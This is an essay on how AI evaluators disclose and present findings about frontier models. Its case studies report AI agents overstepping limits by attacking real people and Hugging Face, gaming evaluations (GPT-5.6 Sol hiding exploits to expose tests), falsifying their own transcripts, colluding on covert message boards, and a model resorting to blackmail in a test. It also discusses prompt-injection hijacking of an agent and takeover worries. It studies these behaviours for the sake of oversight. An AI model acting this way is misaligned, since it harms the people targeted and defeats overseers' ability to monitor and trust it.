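CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, followed the usual order for disclosing software flaws in July 2025. It was testing ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf and which OpenAI had released on 17 July. CAISI found two flaws. At first it thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent through material the agent reads. The combination worked about half the time, and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers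 the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI published that account on 12 September without giving the exact day of discovery. If CAISI found the flaws in the second half of July, the public waited roughly six to eight weeks to learn of them. Under Project Zero's policy, the details would have come out in the second half of August.

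The delay did users little harm because the fix was in place. A better criticism is that the public learned the details from the company whose product had the flaws. In its own statement, published by NIST on 25 September, CAISI said only that it had helped identify security issues, and referred readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI did include the unflattering success rate, but nothing in the public record shows that CAISI would have published it if OpenAI had not.

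The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in July 2026, because its own tests were causing the harm. It had given AI agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

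The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted. Cyber Daily dates the public report to 4 August, a week after the discovery.

| | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | AISI and the hacking challenge |
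|---|---|---|
| Discovery | July 2025, exact day not public | 28 July 2026 |
| First notice outside the evaluator | OpenAI, "immediately" | GitHub, before 4 August; exact day not public |
| Harm stopped | Within one business day of notice | Within about an hour of discovery |
| Publication | 12 September 2025, by OpenAI | 4 August 2026, by AISI |

AISI could publish sooner because it could end the harm by itself, without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to fix anything. An outline of what the agents had done also probably gave attackers little they could reuse. AISI told the people at risk before it told the public, which was right because some of them had received harmful files. It has not said when it told the two developers, but it was investigating the incident with them by the time it published.

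AISI also had a conflict of interest. It had left the internet connection open, had no live monitoring of the tests, and had set up some of the tasks incorrectly. An evaluator whose mistakes contributed to an incident has the same temptation as a developer to play it down. AISI admitted these mistakes and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

### When the contract forbids publication

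The hardest case is a serious harm that continues while the contract forbids the evaluators to publish it. Suppose the developer accepts that the coding agent is leaking passwords but wants to wait to fix the leak until the next major release, three months away. The developer also won't switch off the feature or warn customers, and the contract bars the evaluators from disclosing anything non-public without its consent.

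They should first raise the finding with more senior people at the company, which the contract will almost certainly allow. They should do this in writing, say how many customers they think are affected and what the developer could do today, and set a deadline of a day or two. If their usual contact doesn't act, they can go to the chief executive and then to the board, as Transluce's terms at OpenAI allow. The developer may prefer to discuss it by phone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, because a written record might help prove negligence. That possibility also makes a letter to the board harder to ignore than a call to an engineer.

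The evaluators can also refuse to endorse the product. They can tell the developer that it may not cite their review as evidence of safety, and that they won't sign any conclusion calling the risk low. This gives them some influence if the developer was planning to use their name. But it doesn't help customers, who won't know an endorsement is missing.

The evaluators could withdraw publicly and say that their contract prevents them from explaining why. Reporters and regulators would start asking questions. But customers still wouldn't know to change their passwords, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the evaluators had left because of a dangerous product or a dispute unrelated to safety. The evaluators would also no longer be able to see whether the leak was continuing. Withdrawal makes more sense when a developer is using the evaluators' reputation to mislead people than when customers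 need a specific warning.

Because the agent is on sale, the evaluators may be able to publish without breaking the contract if they buy the product like any other customer and reproduce the leak. Some contracts may forbid using confidential knowledge to guide such a search, so the evaluators should ask a lawyer first. This approach won't work for a model that the developer uses only internally.

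### Telling a regulator

SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for any member of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports to the Office are exempt from the state's public records law, so an evaluator could send one without making the developer's secrets public.

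But the definition is narrow. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over a billion dollars in damage from one incident. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Leaked passwords would almost certainly not qualify, though an agent that secretly switched off its own monitor in ordinary use might. Even if an incident qualifies, the Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

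Being allowed to send a report also doesn't guarantee protection afterwards. SB 53 protects whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger at the organisation where they work) only if they are employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that contractors and evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even in an emergency.

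An employee who knows about the same problem may therefore be in a safer position than the evaluator. SB 53 bans large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects any employee who reports a breach to the authorities, but it does not protect an evaluator who does the same.

US federal law gives outsiders a little more protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, individuals, whether or not they are employees, are immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover publication or reports of a danger that breaks no law. It also may not prevent a claim for breach of contract or stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access.

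A federal bill written for the AI industry would also leave gaps. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect independent contractors as well as employees, but it was still in committee in June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* reported. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the person's work, so it might not cover evaluators that take no fee from the developer, such as METR and Transluce, even though refusing payment makes them more independent. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would close this gap by covering anyone with access to a system under a written agreement. The remedies would still suit employees better, because an evaluator who loses access to a developer has usually not lost a job that a court could restore.

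The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader. It covers employees, self-employed people and those who work for contractors, provided they learned of the problem through their work. It can protect public disclosure when there is an imminent danger to the public, and a contract can't waive the rights it grants. It applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields. These include data protection, so leaked passwords could qualify, and the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. It is less clear whether an unpaid evaluator counts as a contractor, and an American evaluator working at an American developer might find it hard to rely on the directive.

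### Breaking the contract

If every other route fails, the evaluators can publish anyway. The developer could sue them and end their access, and other developers might be less willing to let evaluators in. Staff who had spoken to them in confidence could also suffer. Given these risks, an evaluator shouldn't break a contract over a disputed test result or a misleading sentence in a report.

Breach is easiest to defend when harm is continuing and four conditions are met: the evaluators have observed the harm directly, the developer's leadership has refused to act after a clear written warning, no regulator will act in time, and publication would give people a warning they need to protect themselves. The case of the leaking agent could meet all four conditions within a week or two. The evaluators should then publish only what customers need to protect themselves: "This agent can expose your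 passwords. Change them and stop using it until the developer confirms a fix." Customers don't need internal messages, training records or the location of the files.

An emergency clause agreed before the work starts would spare evaluators this choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements for jailbreak programmes to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Embedded assessors could ask for the same terms, plus a right to warn people directly if the developer hasn't stopped a serious, continuing harm within an agreed number of days. A developer that expects to act responsibly would give up very little by agreeing.

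## Presenting findings without manipulating anyone

An evaluator that is free to publish can still mislead people using only true statements. Manipulation here means influencing people by means other than the evidence. An evaluator can manipulate readers through its tone or its choice of what to report, or by designing a test mainly for its emotional effect. It can manipulate a developer by threatening bad publicity.

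Evaluators who find that a model is dangerous should want to persuade people of it, which they can do without manipulating anyone. A useful check is whether they could tell readers why they presented a finding as they did without spoiling the effect. They could say that a finding came first because it affects most customers, but a finding would lose some of its effect if they admitted it came first because it was the creepiest of the 200 transcripts.

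### Selection and tone

The invented model deliberately failed a biology test in 30 of 200 runs. An evaluator who wanted to frighten people could open with the most sinister transcript and put the failure rate in an appendix. One who wanted to please the developer could write that the model "did its best in 85% of runs". Both accounts would be true, but they would mislead most readers.

The evaluator can legitimately put the failures first, because if a model sometimes withholds information, all its other scores are harder to trust. The evaluator should give that reason and print the failure rate beside the transcript. It can also call the result alarming, as long as it shows readers the fact that led it to say so and they can judge for themselves.

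Brief notes on how quotations were combined or edited help keep readers from being misled. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR strung together three quotations from agents' written reasoning to illustrate how an agent typically joined in, and it noted in the caption that they came from different agents. METR also bolded parts of some quotations and said that it had added the bold.

In August 2025 METR published a note on how it tries to communicate surprising results that people are likely to misread. One of the two extremes it rejected was stating only the lesson that the evaluator wants readers to learn, which works only if the evaluator is right. METR wrote that its view of the world is surely often wrong, and that in those cases it would be playing down evidence that should change people's minds, including its own.

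At the other extreme, an evaluator could publish exactly what it measured and leave readers to interpret it. This keeps the evaluator's opinions out, but readers in a hurry will misunderstand the data in ways the evaluator could have predicted. Refusing to write a summary doesn't help either, because somebody who knows less will write one. METR therefore tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper.

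### The headline on the 2025 developer trial

METR wrote the note after a trial whose result had surprised it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools made 16 programmers faster. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers defined the effect as

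(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

The programmers' tasks took a measured 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they guessed that it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The researchers could have reported the more dramatic 34% difference between the raw averages. Their 19% figure corrects for the fact that the tasks with AI had turned out slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

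METR didn't need privileged access for this trial, because the programmers worked on public projects with AI tools that anyone could get. METR also released the data, so anyone who thought it had chosen the wrong headline could check. Readers of a report from inside an AI company usually can't check the data, so its writers need to take even more care over the summary.

METR considered giving its main chart the paper's neutral title, but expected many people to see only the chart and invent their own conclusion. It also considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence that developers overestimated the speedup was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the slowdown's confidence interval (2% to 39%) came close to zero. METR also thought the lesson about overestimation was more likely to hold elsewhere.

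METR chose to say that AI slowed the programmers down. It was confident it had measured a real effect in this group, and thought that talking only about overestimates would understate that effect. The result was also in some tension with METR's earlier research, which had found that AI could complete increasingly long tasks, and an evaluator has to be especially careful not to bury a result like that. METR used the title and subtitle to give the programmers' experience, the size of the projects, and the number of people and tasks.

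Some of this context got lost anyway. Fortune presented the study as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, which is a much broader claim than a study of 16 programmers could support.

METR's later work points the other way, though weakly. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less among new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it, so the experiment probably missed the work on which AI helped most. METR thought it likely that AI now sped programmers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

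People misread these results in opposite directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, described the estimate for the original programmers as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's notation may have caused this second error, because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means time saved, but a reader could easily take a negative speedup for a slowdown.

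METR decided not to lead with the 2025 trial's finding that participants badly misjudged how AI affected their own work, but that finding has held up better than the one it led with. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubted that the effect was so large, partly because of the 2025 participants' errors. Its own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

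This doesn't mean METR chose the wrong headline in 2025. It couldn't have known how quickly the tools would improve, and the paper's title limits the result to "Early-2025 AI", so the finding could go out of date without becoming false.

METR faced a similar choice in November 2026, when it reported on AI research at Anthropic. Staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR's main estimate was far less dramatic, a rough doubling of the pace of progress on "well specified tasks". Even so, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* began by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly, and mentioned the type of task only further down. Researchers therefore have to put any essential qualification in the sentence that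 journalists will copy.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing headline number

Sometimes an evaluator can't honestly give a headline number. METR faced this problem in June 2026, when its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

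METR could have published only the lowest figure and truthfully said that it had followed its standard method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put that figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so readers might have concluded that OpenAI was falling behind. The highest figure would have suggested a huge leap, but it was well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating runs was no better, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

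METR endorsed none of its own estimates, but it used other evidence to answer the most important safety question. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said their review had not changed the post's conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

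The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* accused METR of presenting an old problem as new and urgent to justify greater access to AI companies. People have known since at least 1960 that machines may game the measures set for them. METR does have an interest in access, and it used the evaluation to argue that only deep access to internal systems could show whether models were learning to evade monitoring. But it gave readers both the estimates and its reasons for distrusting them, so they can accept both without accepting the argument for access.

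### Threatening a developer with publicity

Suppose the evaluator in the biology case tells the developer, "Show us two more training runs, or we'll make sure the newspapers call this a bioweapons model." The evaluator is offering to change its description of the danger in return for access that might benefit the public but doesn't make the model any safer. Readers may then get a milder or harsher report than the evidence warrants, depending on whether the developer gives in.

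A legitimate warning can sound almost as tough: "We publish on 1 March. If you have fixed the problem by then, we'll say so." The developer can get a better report only by fixing the problem. Google's Project Zero puts a lot of pressure on software companies with its 90-day deadline, but it applies the same rule to all of them, and a company can't bargain for a kinder write-up.

Evaluators usually want something from the developer, such as more records or another contract. They can protect themselves by writing down their conclusions before discussing these requests. If the conclusions later change, the evaluators should be able to point to the new evidence that changed them.

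Researchers can still criticise a developer in public, including one that gave them access. In its May 2026 review, METR wrote that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the staff survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. The criticism was embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company could answer each point, and readers could judge the answers.

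Evaluators can also campaign openly for better rules. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. METR does this kind of work and would gain from the change, but it made its case publicly to the whole industry, so anyone who suspected self-interest could say so. An evaluator who threatened a company would do it in private, where nobody else could object.

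### Tests designed to shock

METR wrote in its 2025 note that it tries to do research that would convince an "intelligent, informed and sceptical audience". It avoids creating evaluations that it expects to provoke strong emotions but doesn't consider meaningful.

A test that is both shocking and informative is harder to judge. Anthropic's blackmail experiment, an example of elicited behaviour, was probably both. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the experiment was meant to give them something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

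Anthropic described its purpose differently, as finding risks early enough to prevent them. It said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use and that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. In a passage that Willison reproduced, it also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which putting so many important facts side by side in the prompts may have inclined the model to use them, as a playwright uses a gun the audience has already seen.

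The experiment still produced evidence against the idea that Claude Opus 4 was only playing along with an obvious test. The model resorted to blackmail far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. The researchers may have wanted both to learn something and to shock people, and outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more to them.

Researchers could check whether the affair changes the result by replacing it in the emails with an error in an expenses claim and leaving everything else alone. If the model threatened the man just as often, the affair had mostly added publicity, and they could lead with the duller version. If the rate fell, they would have learned that the model responds to the strength of its leverage. A frightening scenario needs no such justification when it is the risk being tested, because researchers can't test whether a model will help make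 nerve gas without mentioning nerve gas.

### Ajeya Cotra's personal post

Researchers also have opinions that go beyond what their organisation can establish. Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The core takeaways in their report, published on 26 August 2026, cover what the agents did and what seemed to motivate them. Within days, Cotra posted on her own Substack and labelled the post as her personal view, not that of her employer or fellow investigators.

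She wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quoted her reasons. She expected that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, covert operation inside an AI company within six months, and thought it plausible that this could escalate into a takeover. There is no agreed way to measure how close an attack comes to a takeover, so METR could not have published that figure as a finding. She gave it in a personal post and wrote "feels like", so readers could see that it was her own impression.

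Some still took her to be predicting a takeover within six months, and on 30 August she added an explanation in response to questions.

Cotra and METR clearly separated the report's findings from her own opinions, but other people did not always do so. Platformer noted that she was writing on Substack, but presented the findings and her opinions as one story. On his podcast, Patel introduced her as one of the report's authors before a conversation that went well beyond the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her later statement that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and identified her as a member of METR's technical staff. But the same list described Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as speaking in his personal capacity.

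A disclaimer can't remove the authority that inside access gives a researcher. People listen to Cotra's opinions about the attack partly because she has read transcripts that they can't. A researcher in her position should therefore say whether an opinion depends on anything confidential. If it does, readers have even less evidence for judging it than they have for judging the report.

Even so, publishing the post was better than keeping quiet, because it is useful to know that someone who saw the evidence came away frightened. If she had used alarmed language in the report instead, readers would have struggled to separate her reaction from the findings. Organisations can help by disclosing how much their staff disagree, as METR did in its November report on Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

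### When calm wording understates the danger

Neutral prose can also mislead. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that the blog post in which OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face attack had an "innocuous title" but contained "bombshell news". A newsletter post, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, made a similar complaint about the press, which had mostly published brief, low-key articles about news the writer thought deserved banner headlines. Evaluators who think a danger is grave but describe it so calmly that nobody worries give readers a false belief, just as they would by exaggerating.

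METR wrote in its 2025 note that it generally puts accuracy, integrity and rigour first, even when this reduces its influence. It acknowledged that there can be a place for communication that is more like advocacy.

This is a strong answer for evaluators with privileged access, because if they exaggerate once, people could refuse to listen the next time, when the danger could be worse. Willison (2026) quoted a similar principle, that people should be most careful about their claims "when raising the alarm". Restrained reports can still cause plenty of alarm if the facts are bad enough. Platformer described astonished messages spreading on social media within hours of the 91-page report on the attack.

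"Incident" and "attack" can both be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't decide which word to use. An evaluator who always picks the milder one also steers readers. METR set out its principle after a study of programmers' speed, where a misreading might lead a company to buy the wrong software. But if a model is about to cause serious harm, readers may lose far more by underestimating it than by worrying unnecessarily for a month.

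Developers' comments on a draft can also change its tone. METR edited the tone of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. Developers seldom ask for a draft to sound more alarming, so an evaluator who guards only against exaggeration will probably drift towards understatement.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by saying how serious they think a finding is and why: "This is the worst case we have examined, because the agent concealed what it was doing, and we think customers should stop using it." They could then show the summary to a few people who haven't seen the evidence and ask them how likely serious harm is. If those readers' estimates are far below the evaluators' own, the evaluators should rewrite the summary, even if every sentence in it is correct.

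## A worked case: the August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software by one particular route. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR as a contractor. They published their report on 26 August, the same day as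 OpenAI's.

### Setting the dates and the questions

On 28 July, METR published its own list of what such an investigation should cover, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. METR wrote that OpenAI chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigators' remit. Nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later.

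In a short public summary, METR said OpenAI had defined the period as 7 to 13 July. This fairly describes the evidence, but it makes the agreed scope look narrower than it was.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
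5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The agreement excluded at least as much as it covered:

- the covert message boards that agents had been using in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
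- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else
- how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and the accuracy of its report.

The Decoder had reported that METR considered two questions central to any such investigation: what "motives" drove the misbehaviour, and how those motives arose from training and deployment. The agreement let the investigators look for motives but not trace them back to training.

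The exclusion of training limited what they could explain. They found that the test had probably pushed agents towards cheating, since its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into by the intended route. One researcher also said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain why they took orders from one another. This was a good lead, but following it up was out of scope. The seventh question was reasonable in itself, but by adding it and excluding training, OpenAI got a report that could cover flaws in the test but not in OpenAI's training methods.

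### Six days on site

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and the evidence changed a good deal in between:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
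| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered most of the relevant activity |

The 1.2 million entries came to just over 70,000 separate messages and files, because most entries were fragments of files.

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader collection so they could be more confident that they had seen everything relevant. They said they were also willing to proceed with the transcripts they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing transcripts because assembling the full set would have taken substantial extra time.

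On 7 August they submitted a draft warning that they might have missed important events. Five days later OpenAI sent comments, confirmed through its own check that most of the activity was missing, and offered a more complete set. The warning seems to have helped secure this offer, which the request on 3 August had not. Evaluators who can't demand evidence can still show the developer what they will have to write without it. This puts pressure on the developer, but it differs from the kind of threat described earlier because the warning was true and only better evidence could remove it.

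The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. She said they learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on their last day. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public would have had a much poorer report that might have looked just as authoritative.

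The researchers could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, so they couldn't check them when writing elsewhere. For example, METR described an agent that other agents had pressed to sacrifice its own chances on the test for the group. METR explained in a footnote that it had added the story off site, and that the analysis it was using didn't make clear whether the agent had done so.

The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems, though they could ask for more data, and they questioned nine of the company's researchers in some depth. More seriously, they couldn't run the internal model behind roughly 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, which was an understandable precaution, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody could change the instructions to see whether the model behaved differently, so the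 investigators had to infer the reasons for its behavior from the text it had generated.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators had what seemed to be a nearly complete record of the message board, but they didn't know what share of the relevant transcripts OpenAI had given them. They could estimate this by picking messages at random and checking whether the transcripts showed an agent writing each one. If they found half the messages, they probably had transcripts for about half the activity.

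METR first did this on the second visit. Of 100 random messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI looked harder and found six. It then sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated the true share at about 30%. The larger sample was useful because three out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

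The investigators repeated the test with the larger set of transcripts. They traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact action that had produced each one. For another six, they identified an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had posted it, but not the exact action. One message remained untraced. METR concluded that its transcripts included the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity. It estimated that the transcripts recorded a smaller share of the activity itself, a bit over 90%, because many had pieces missing.

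These are good results, though 100 messages is a small sample. With one miss, the true share of activity from known agents could be as low as about 95% through sampling error alone. "Well over 95%" is therefore a best estimate, not a guaranteed minimum.

The test could also miss agents that communicated only outside the main message board. OpenAI had found the additional transcripts by searching for agents that used the board, so these agents could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators' scans suggested that only a small minority of communication happened outside the board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen, but had not checked it carefully.

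Agents could also have deleted messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July, because by then the agents had gained permissions that probably allowed deletion. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages during the period it studied, and thought it unlikely that they had changed the record much. It could not rule this out because it had no transcripts from the days when agents had those permissions.

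Even with these gaps, the method was much better than accepting a developer's assurance that it had supplied everything important. It also takes little enough effort that other evaluators can copy it whenever they have two records of the same events.

### Relying on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people couldn't have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). He told the newspaper reporters that the analysis agents were "a little bit sloppy".

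The analysis agents did some sloppy work. METR reported that one missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without drawing attention to the most important findings, so checking their work was a large job.

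Sol also tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first write-up may have been too harsh, partly because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk described the analysis agents as "very credulous".

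Finally, Sol might have lied. The investigators noticed no specific case, but weren't confident that they would have caught one. They also worried that reading the transcripts could make Sol more inclined to collude with the agents in them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the analysis agents would sabotage this investigation, but he expected that to change in future investigations.

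These problems affect some findings more than others. In the earlier ranking of evidence, a message that an investigator has read is a raw record, while Sol's opinion of a thousand transcripts is closer to an account from an unreliable staff member. A researcher can check the record to confirm that the message board existed or that an agent wrote a particular sentence. Although Sol carried out the tracing test, a person could look up the matches it produced.

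The findings that agents rarely or never did something are much weaker. Sol's searches found that agents rarely wrote about evading human detection, and that only three to six of them considered alerting a human. No agent tried to alert one. A reader who took the transcripts at face value would miss the evidence that might contradict the finding about evasion. METR's first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and a later search found 96 of them but missed one by the agent that had founded the message board.

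OpenAI had originally said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer. Sol tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators hadn't had time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence supports METR's wording, "seemed primarily motivated", but not a firm claim that the agents didn't care about the solutions.

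Some of Sol's errors made the agents look better, but METR also worried that Sol had exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. The more dramatic stories in the report therefore call for a little caution, as do the reassuring findings.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treated the investigation as a real-world test of whether people could use AI to defend themselves against rogue AI, and thought it "came up short". This is a little harsh, because without AI nobody could have produced a report like this in the time available. Using a different company's model might have reduced the risk of collusion, but would have meant giving a competitor's system the confidential reasoning of OpenAI's agents.

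### What OpenAI could remove

Before the work began, METR and Redwood secured the right to describe its general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This power was broad, since almost everything in the transcripts was non-public, and broader than the one OpenAI accepted in its later agreement with Apollo.

The private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR chose the thirty it considered most important and paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. In at least one case it was too unsure of the meaning to publish either the excerpt or a paraphrase.

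The markings are simple and very useful because readers always know whose words they are reading, but paraphrasing still hides the agents' style and reasoning. The agents' own writing is clipped and strange, as in "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's paraphrases are in ordinary English and make the agents sound more like people thinking calmly. The one agent that METR described as refusing to take part at all appears only in paraphrase, so outside researchers can't study its actual reasoning, even though that might help anyone trying to make other agents refuse.

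Other redactions affected the numbers. Agents' workspaces sometimes crashed and restarted, wiping recent activity from the transcripts. METR calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time, but estimated that only 3% to 4% of their activity was missing. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower estimate. In a chart of the restarts, METR warned that it might have rounded the counts "in some way that we are intentionally not describing". These disclosures let readers know why they can't properly check the estimate or the counts.

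### Reading the redaction statement

METR put a one-sentence statement about redactions on the report's first page. It is carefully worded, and each phrase limits what readers can infer from it:

- "Except where explicitly noted" means that the assurance doesn't apply to the redactions marked in the text. Some of those could be important. For example, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model, and readers have to find that note for themselves.
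- "OpenAI redacted" covers only what OpenAI took out. It doesn't cover evidence that OpenAI never supplied, subjects excluded from the start, or anything the investigators decided to leave out.
- "No additional information that was important" leaves room for unmarked redactions that METR considered unimportant. METR explained that the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction, and that the statement was there to reveal whether they had failed to agree on an important one.
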